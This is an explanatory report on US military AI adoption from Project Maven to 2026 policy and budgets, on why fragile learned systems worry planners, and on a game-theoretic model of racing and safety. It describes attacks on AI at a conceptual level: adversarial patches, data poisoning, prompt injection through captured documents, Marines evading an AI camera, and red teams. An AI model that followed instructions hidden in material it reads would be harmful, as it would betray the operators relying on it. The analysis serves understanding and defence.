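# Military AI and strategic competition: why the United States worries about fragile systems

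## What militaries use AI for, and what makes it fragile

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in aerial video, sorting intelligence for a commander or steering a drone. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The United States is adopting such software fast and treats the pace as a race, chiefly with China, but it also worries that some of these systems are fragile. Fragility, or brittleness, means a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those in training or when someone alters the inputs. Robustness means that performance holds up under changed conditions and deliberate interference.

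Armies have always gone to war with flawed equipment, and many of the flaws never helped an enemy. A flaw in a military AI system helps a rival much more if the rival can predict or control the failures it causes. If a detector misses one truck in twenty at random, its owner can plan around the misses. The rival gains much more if he knows beforehand which truck the detector will miss, or can choose the truck.

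### Three uses

The Pentagon's best-known AI effort, Project Maven, began with recognising objects in sensor data. By 2017 the department's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. On 26 April that year, Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up a team to automate part of the viewing for the campaign against the Islamic State, in the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* covers a conference where the team's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, described the plan. The software was to pick out 38 classes of object in moving or still imagery, and he hoped it would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He did not expect AI to select targets in combat "any time soon".

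Decision support is software that sorts data, proposes targets or recommends actions, while a person makes the decision. The main American example grew out of the same project. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built, brings sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, users identify targets, weigh response options and track the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a picture of the screen: yellow outlines for potential targets, blue ones for friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender that proposes a weapon and munition for each target. Its use has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official whom Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January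 2026 and above 100,000 by September, with the war against Iran in between. (Tom's Hardware had earlier given 20,000 "active" users, so the counts probably measure different things.)

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out part of a task, such as navigation or target selection, without an operator's direction. A drone has some autonomy if, after jamming cuts its radio link, it can steer itself over the last stretch to a vehicle its operator has already chosen. It has much more if it also chooses the vehicle. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first with a dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. According to MeriTalk, the line covers aircraft, ground vehicles, ships, underwater craft and supporting software. Uncrewed aircraft account for $9.4 billion of it, according to Tom's Hardware.

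In practice these uses overlap. An autonomous drone that hunts vehicles relies on object recognition, and many of Maven's target proposals start from a detection in an image. A recognition error can therefore affect later steps, including the choice of target, before anyone has a chance to notice it.

### How a model learns, and where the learning stops

Cukor described a Maven algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. A program that short cannot hold a description of 38 kinds of object. The model distinguishes a truck from a tent using its parameters, which are numbers learned from data. A typical vision model has millions of them. Work's memo therefore made data labelling one of the team's first duties, and Cukor had a large group of analysts and engineers clean up footage before any algorithm went to a war zone. Because the distinctions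 are stored in the parameters, nobody can find the flaws of such a system by reading its code.

In rough outline, training starts when a person draws a box round an object in a video frame and labels it "truck". The model receives the frame as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a score for each class of object. At first the model's parameters are more or less random, so the scores are worthless. The software measures the gap between the scores and the label, calculates which small change to each parameter would have narrowed it, and makes those changes. It repeats this with the other frames, going through the whole collection many times. Engineers then test the model on labelled frames that they held back from training.

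This procedure lowers the average error over the examples at hand, so it gives reason to trust the model on new images only to the extent that they resemble those examples. The frames held back for testing often come from the same cameras, seasons and places as the rest. An average can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a detector is right 98 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent of the time in smoke. If smoke fills 5 per cent of the test frames, the detector scores 96.1 per cent and looks ready for service. On a battlefield where smoke fills 70 per cent of the frames, the same detector is right 71.4 per cent of the time.

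Two other features make unfamiliar inputs worse than difficult ones. First, training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would think it relevant. If most trucks in the training footage stand on sand, a sandy background raises the score for "truck", and a truck on snow may score poorly. Second, a simple classifier has no category for unfamiliar objects. It spreads its scores over the classes it has, so it may give a wrong label and a high score to a kind of object absent from the training data. Engineers can add checks for unfamiliar inputs, but those checks also have to work on inputs that nobody collected in advance.

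Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a related way from text. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next piece of a passage. Further training then makes it more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model writes fluently whether or not its facts are right. Such models are already part of the uses above. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, has 1.7 million users, according to ExecutiveGov. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, says that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

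### Failures that arise by themselves and failures that someone causes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The smoke and the snow are examples. Weather, a new camera or a vehicle model that entered service last year can cause it without any enemy action. Hallucination, in which a language model produces a false statement as if it were fact, also happens without an opponent. The Marine Corps accounts for this in its rules for GenAI.mil, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*: outputs may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and users must verify them independently before putting them into official products.

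Induced failures are those that someone brings about on purpose, and the main kinds differ in what the attacker has to reach:

- An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, for instance a vehicle carrying a printed patch whose pattern throws off the scores. The attacker needs only to place something in front of the sensor, though designing the pattern is easier with some knowledge of the model.
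- Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns, so that it later fails or misbehaves. Here the attacker has to get at the data before or during training, perhaps years before the effect shows.
- Prompt injection works on language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a captured document or a web page, and the model then follows them. This is possible because the user's request and the document reach the model as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between the two.

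These three techniques are forms of counter-AI, military writers' term for measures meant to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI systems. A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system to find the weaknesses before an opponent does.

The two families can overlap. Task & Purpose's *Marines must complete new course on the 'practical application' of AI* describes an experiment in which Marines got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults, walking behind a tree and crouching under a cardboard box. The Marines induced the failure deliberately, but they needed no mathematics or access to the model. Their tricks presumably worked because people rarely moved or looked like that in the training data, which is also distribution shift, except that the Marines chose the shift.

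The distinction still matters, because the remedies differ. More varied training data and wider tests do a good deal against spontaneous failure, since the weather does not go looking for the gaps that remain. An opponent does look for them, and needs to find only one. He can also pick his moment, whereas a spontaneous error comes when it comes. (He may exploit even that sort, of course, if he learns that a detector fails in fog and moves his forces on foggy days.)

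Most of these errors still have to get past a person. Palantir says, in a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. How much this protects against errors depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who has seen a system be right several hundred times in a row has good reason to relax, and having less time per decision makes a proper check harder. According to Tom's Hardware, the director of the agency that then oversaw Maven said that it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. These figures come from different settings, and neither measures how carefully anyone checked. But if 20 people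 did divide 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation, enough to look at a picture but hardly enough to check the source to see whether the picture shows what the label claims.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Warnings about military AI tend to conflate three claims: that a system makes mistakes, that an opponent can cause it to make mistakes, and that those mistakes change the outcome of a conflict. Evidence for one claim often provides little or no support for another.

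It is easiest to establish that a system makes errors, because every learned model has an error rate that a test can measure. The rate means little unless evaluators also know how it compares with that of the analyst or older equipment the model replaces, and in which conditions it rises.

It takes more evidence to show that an opponent can cause the error. The opponent needs access to the inputs, the training data or the documents, and the method has to work through dust, at odd angles and against a model that the opponent has probably never examined. *SABER*, an outline by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, of a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, traces the manipulation of inputs back to research from 2014 and lists poisoning and physical patches among the known risks. It also says that researchers usually tested such attacks under far more controlled conditions than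 a battlefield offers, and that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. But it adds that the Pentagon has only a limited ability to assess its deployed systems for such weaknesses, so the lack of demonstrations may partly reflect a lack of trying. *SABER* concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The red team is meant to assess them on autonomous ground and air systems that could reach units within one to three years.

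The strategic importance of an error depends on the whole force rather than on the model. If a patch hides one truck from one drone, the drone's owner misses one truck. The loss grows if many units depend on the same software, if no other sensor or person would catch the mistake, and if the opponent knows the trick has worked and has forces ready to exploit it. A laboratory accuracy score measures none of these conditions. An error could also do a country serious damage without any action by its rival, for example by causing a false alarm during a tense week or a strike on the wrong building.

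### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

Operational units already use these systems or soon will, and the offices in charge of them have changed names and reporting lines several times. Work wanted Maven's algorithms built into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. That year the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to her. By the time it became fully operational on 1 June 2022, it had absorbed the centre,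 the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer and a data platform called Advana, according to Demarest's *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (2022).

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down one level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion" and quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the 2018 centre, who thought it signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. A defence official told MeriTalk that the move instead served a uniform "AI-first" push. Later decisions about Maven fit the official's account better. In a letter of 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable, long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence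 Agency to the CDAO, which seems odd at first because MeriTalk lists Maven among the programmes that formed the CDAO.

The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since an executive order of September 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the order's text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* paraphrases the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports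 that the Navy has since applied the change to its correspondence, operation orders and wargame documents.

The new usage can mislead, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence overall, as UA.News also points out in *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. A 2026 document about fielding "SI" may describe only a program that finds trucks. This report uses "AI", which is still the term in statutes, older contracts and the research literature.

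On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes, including Maven, continue unchanged, and its mission is now to enable an "SI-First" military, according to a release quoted by The Vanguard USA. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes."

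## Why the United States says it must adopt AI quickly

Most of the reasons American officials give for adopting AI are reasons to adopt it eventually, not quickly. A backlog of unwatched video, for example, justifies buying software to watch it, but not putting that software into service before testing is finished. To justify haste, officials argue that rivals are adopting AI too and that the side that improves faster will win. They make these arguments in documents ranging from a 2021 commission report to orders and budget papers from late 2026. Over those years, the case for speed grew and the warnings that once accompanied it became rare.

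### The military reasons

The oldest reason is that sensors collect more data than people can examine. This problem led to Project Maven in 2017. Four years later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which had a mandate to advise the president and Congress, made a broader case for adopting AI quickly. In *The Final Report*, the commission expected intelligence work to benefit from rapid adoption more than any other national security mission.

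In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders work on AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). AI agents are programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, and the kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, striking and checking the result. If software shortens each step, a commander may be able to decide sooner and hit a mobile launcher before it drives away. Hegseth does not say how much time the agents should save, and most of the memorandum is about buying and updating software faster.

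Autonomy also helps a drone when jamming cuts its radio link, but Hegseth never mentions jamming in the memorandum. He promises more computing power "from datacenters to the edge", which includes devices in or near the fighting. A unit cut off from distant servers would need that, but the connection to jamming is an inference because Hegseth does not explain what this computing power is for.

Crewless aircraft can protect people by letting a force strike without endangering a pilot, an advantage of drones that Reuters mentions in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* also seeks money to "protect American service members from adversary unmanned systems". An official who spoke to DefenseScoop (2026) pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale", and said that the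 department had to work out how to use this to protect its force.

Official statements from late 2026 focus mainly on fielding large numbers of weapons at low cost. "Today we need both quality and quantity," Hegseth said in a speech on 30 September, arguing that cheap computing, AI and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike". Two months later, the officials setting up a new drone command wrote that its mission included "winning the cost exchange", according to an order quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The cost exchange compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to stop it. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that the Pentagon began an initiative in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years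 for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. An opponent who fired a million-dollar missile at each drone would spend about 340 times what the drone cost. Cheap drones can fly without AI, but each remotely piloted drone needs an operator, so a force would struggle to use thousands at once unless software did some of the flying.

These reasons would largely hold even if no rival had any AI, but rivalry makes adoption urgent. In his memorandum, Hegseth calls the transformation "a race" and writes that the American military must build on its lead over its adversaries, though he does not name China. President Trump did name China in a post of 2 December 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* quotes. To justify his defence budget request, he claimed that Chinese military spending exceeds $4 trillion when subsidies are included.

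### The Commission's two recommendations

The 2021 Commission also wanted the Department of Defense to adopt AI quickly, and set a deadline of 2025 for laying the foundations for using it widely across the department. The Commission added that even with good technology, American forces would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield without the right concepts and operations for using it.

The same report set the condition that the department should develop and field AI "with justified confidence", which it connected with robust and reliable systems, testing, how people and machines work together, leadership and accountability. It also described military and even humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, but called for the United States to reduce their strategic risks, partly through steps with its competitors.

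*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of the NSCAI report, gives the reason for the condition. The commissioners counted attacks on AI systems among five AI-related threats that opponents were already using against the United States or soon would. These attacks include evasion, data poisoning, copying models and exploiting ordinary software flaws. Because AI systems depend on large amounts of data, the commissioners wrote, small manipulations of that data can greatly change a system's behaviour. They also thought that engineers had, "with rare exceptions", treated protection as an afterthought. In a survey they cite, only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

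The Commission called this threat "not hypothetical", but the attacks it cited had affected commercial systems. They are good evidence that an opponent can make some learned systems fail, though they don't show whether the same methods work against a military sensor in the field. According to DARPA's outline for its battlefield red team, there had still been no practical demonstration of such attacks in operational settings.

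The commissioners proposed a national framework under which every agency would work out how an opponent could attack its key AI systems and how to defend them. They also wanted dedicated red teams, and because few people had the skills, they asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to consider sharing these teams among many developers. On this view, a department can adopt AI quickly if it builds the capacity to test at the same time. If testing lags behind, the advice to adopt quickly conflicts with the advice to test, and the one-line argument for "justified confidence" does not settle which should take priority.

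The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still promoted both adoption and research on robustness. Hegseth cites the plan twice in his memorandum six months later, once to support faster adoption and once to support work with allies, but he does not address the research on robustness. The department also appears not to have fully met the Commission's deadline, because in January 2026 he still wrote of "completing our buildout" of infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent.

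### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, which he distinguishes from one that adds AI to existing procedures. He wants staff to ask how they would have designed a procedure if current AI had existed at the time, and then redesign it that way. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

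Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend, which is different from robustness. A truck detector, for example, has no aims that could diverge from its owner's, but it can still fail in smoke. If Hegseth means alignment in the researchers' sense, the sentence does not cover brittleness. If he means imperfection in general, he is accepting fragile systems in exchange for speed. The broader reading fits the memorandum's other provisions better, because several of them put pressure on testing. He does not estimate either of the risks he compares.

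Seven "pace-setting projects" are to demonstrate the new way of working:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation, with feedback to developers and operators |
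| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" in place of static postures |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for three million civilian and military staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for developing and deploying office agents rapidly and securely |

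Each project has a single accountable leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. A first demonstration with users was due within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The CDAO was to rank these by speed and impact.

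Hegseth's most specific rule is that the latest commercial models should be in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. He says models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and a force that keeps an old model also keeps its known faults. But a new model can have faults that the old one lacked, so evaluators would have to repeat at least some of their tests within the 30 days. An opponent can also start probing the same model, or a close relative of it, on the day it is released. The military version may have different instructions, data and safeguards, which would make this probing less useful, though still of some value.

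Hegseth's list of what he calls blockers includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and authorisations to operate, the formal approvals a system needs before it may run on a military network. "Test and evaluation and certification" is also on the list. He tells officials to judge risks "as if we were at war" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research and engineering chief. The board may waive any requirement not set by statute, including tests required only by the department's own rules. Some approvals may well duplicate one another or take months without making anyone safer. Hegseth does not order an end to testing, but the text contains no minimum that a system must pass before the board waives the rest.

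Several other provisions reward the use of AI. The CDAO is to measure how fast units deploy the seven projects' products, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Later funding will depend mainly on measured use and effect. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy face a review of their resources. The effect on missions is worth measuring, but in peacetime it is much harder to observe than the number of people who log in. A commander who wants to keep a programme funded has a stronger reason to show high use than to look for rare failures.

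Data rules also encourage faster adoption. The CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines, and an office that refuses must justify the refusal within seven days. More varied data can make a model more robust, but wider access also gives an intruder or a disloyal employee more places from which to corrupt that data.

Hegseth's memorandum also requires every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. A supplier could then no longer use its contract to forbid a lawful military task, even if it thought its model too unreliable for that task. Hegseth also rejects models with ideological "tuning", asks for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days and orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

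The memorandum does mention security. The office agents are to be "secure" as well as rapid, new data centres need technical standards, and Swarm Forge includes ways of fighting against AI, which could also reveal weaknesses in American systems. Hegseth also tells the CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation", though "robust" probably means thorough or vigorous here, since it describes the experiments and not the models. He requires modular designs with components that another company can replace, so that a unit does not have to wait for the original contractor to remove a faulty model. The public text does not mention red teams, data poisoning or deceptive inputs, all of which the Commission had covered in 2021. A classified annex may contain more.

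His best argument for speed, which also addresses fragility, is that the department should put AI in operators' hands, gather their feedback within days and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Laboratory tests can't cover everything that happens in a war, and a system that its makers correct every week may work better than one they tested for three years and then left alone. But this depends on operators noticing the failures. They will notice if a drone flies into a tree, but if an opponent hides a truck from a detector, they will see an empty field and won't know there is a failure to report.

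### What the administration asked for and what Congress did

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. That was about 1.3 per cent of the $1.01 trillion national defence request, a total given in the Department of War's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*. Besides money for aircraft, the autonomy request included $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

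The label "autonomy" covers more than AI. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, identified autonomy funding by searching budget documents for terms that included "remotely operated". An aircraft flown by a pilot on the ground therefore counts, even if it carries no learned model. The number of budget lines also shows how many programmes shared the money.

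The fiscal 2027 request was far larger, at $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Most reports described it as an increase for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's share at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million, and the total for drones and counter-drone technology at $75 billion. DefenseScoop calculated a rise of more than 24,000 per cent. The two years' figures are not directly comparable because, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, the 2027 figure combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance.

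ExecutiveGov breaks the $53.6 billion down into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems, $13.5 billion for logistics under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for institutions and personnel. The 2026 autonomy figure of $13.4 billion excluded counter-drone systems. Excluding them here too leaves $39.2 billion, almost three times as much. This fairer comparison still overstates the annual growth somewhat, because the Pentagon's slides describe the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment. A separate $58.5 billion was for AI and battlefield command networks, according to Hindustan Times.

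Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026. The administration had put the $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in a $350 billion package outside the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The package depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending measures by simple majority. House appropriators called this plan "risky and uncoordinated". Their own bill, which the committee approved 34 to 27 in June, contained $1 billion for the DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The administration had requested $54.6 billion for the group, $1 billion more than the $53.6 billion in the package, so the House committee probably funded the regular part of the request and left the rest to reconciliation.

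Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee went a little further. Their bill, summarised in the committee's *Defense, 2027*, provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, which they wanted to move into the base budget. They supported the purpose of the spending but objected to relying on one-time funding. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases, and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone".

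By then the larger package was unlikely to pass. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the House had adopted a budget resolution that allowed the armed services committee $60 billion of the $350 billion, and the Senate had adopted none. That would barely have covered the drone request, leaving almost nothing for missile defence or the rest of the package. In the November elections the Democrats won both chambers, so from January a reconciliation bill would need their support. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Pentagon officials were already working on a total closer to $1.1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion Trump wanted. By December the package seemed to have no way forward, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Meanwhile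 the department was operating under a stopgap law that ran to 11 December, kept spending at 2026 levels and barred most new programmes.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, in his speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Hegseth announced a new organisation to spend such money, the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. A four-star officer will lead it. It is to have "service-like authorities", powers resembling those of the Army or Navy, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the forces. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command, which should begin work on 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports Hegseth's reasoning that Ukraine had shown "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a military needs a system built to adapt.

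The leaders of Project Agincourt, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set closer deadlines on 30 November. They planned to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. Sources disagree about how much of this needs a new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) argues that the president can create the command under existing law, though its intended budget and acquisition powers may need action by Congress. The Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation act included a similar command, but support for AutoWarCom in the final act looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.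 Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) points out that the command's start-up money was supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill.

Some of the reorganisation went ahead anyway. In October the Pentagon began folding the DAWG into a task force under Special Operations Command that supports Project Agincourt, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

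### How much weight official reasons can bear

An order with a deadline and a responsible official is good evidence of intent, because subordinates have to act on it and superiors can check whether they did. A budget request is weaker evidence, since administrations often ask for more than they expect to get. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refused the package, the department would consider dropping some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones and autonomous systems. Dropping them would be stronger evidence of commitment than the $53.6 billion request, because it would show what officials are willing to give up.

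These papers are poor evidence of how well the systems perform. Hegseth's order to put a model into service within 30 days shows how much he values new models, and a later report that units complied would show only that they received one. The figures he requests on deployment speed and use wouldn't show whether the systems work well either. Only the measure of mission effect could reveal that a widely used system is often wrong, and he leaves the CDAO to decide how to calculate it.

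His description of the race also needs evidence from other sources. He says the United States leads but doesn't compare the two sides' systems, and Trump gave his figure for Chinese spending while asking for more money. Officials who want larger budgets and fewer rules benefit from describing a close race. That is a reason to check the claim against Chinese records, but it doesn't prove the claim false. Even an accurate account of China's efforts wouldn't show whether racing makes a state safer.

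## How competition could turn fragile AI into a strategic weakness

A state could win a race to adopt AI and end up less secure than before. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Officials fear that a rival will get ahead, so they shorten testing.
2. Systems then reach units with flaws that longer tests would have found.
3. The force comes to depend on these systems and lets its older methods lapse.
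4. The rival finds a flaw and keeps it secret until a crisis.
5. When the rival uses the flaw, many units fail at the same time.

Every step depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less likely than any part of it. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had, all five would happen about a third of the time. At 50 per cent each, they would all happen about 3 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. Even if the whole chain is unlikely, a small chance of losing a war may justify expensive precautions.

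### How haste lets flaws through

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how schedule pressure cut short testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case is good evidence that haste can let a fatal flaw through, but because the manager blamed a funding deadline, it doesn't show that fear of a foreign rival has the same effect.

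A slow bureaucracy offers little protection against rushing systems through without enough testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

Still, armed forces have strong reasons of their own to test. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. The first step would fail if the law set a minimum level of testing that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive, or if commanders could refuse systems that had not passed.

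The second step assumes that longer tests would have found the flaw, which is doubtful for some AI failures. Mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). A flaw that no planned test would have revealed reaches the field with or without a race. Some systems also fall outside the strictest rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support.

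### A model of racing and safety

Even careful competitors can push each other into taking risks that neither wants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how with a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
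- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*.

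The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets *e* more than if a rival had built it. The cut therefore brings a gain of ε*se*/µ. It also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

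*s* = µ / (*en*)

This holds when µ is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. Since *e* and *n* are both in the denominator, more hostility or more competitors means less safety.

If two teams with µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1 both begin at a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent and its payoff to about 0.403. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from 20 to 50 per cent and each team's payoff has fallen to 0.25. With enmity of 0.6, they would have settled at 0.83, with a 17 per cent chance of disaster.

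In this example, more information makes disaster more likely. The chance is 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and the same if everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leader bases its precautions on the size of its lead and takes hardly any when the second team is close behind. In a real competition, leaders act on what they believe about the gap, so exaggerated reports of a close race could have the same effect as a close race.

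Armstrong and colleagues think their model can apply to other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage. Being first to field a weapon usually brings a smaller advantage, because armies buy many systems over decades and a good drone is still useful to the country that fields it second. Countries therefore have less reason to cut safety in order to win.

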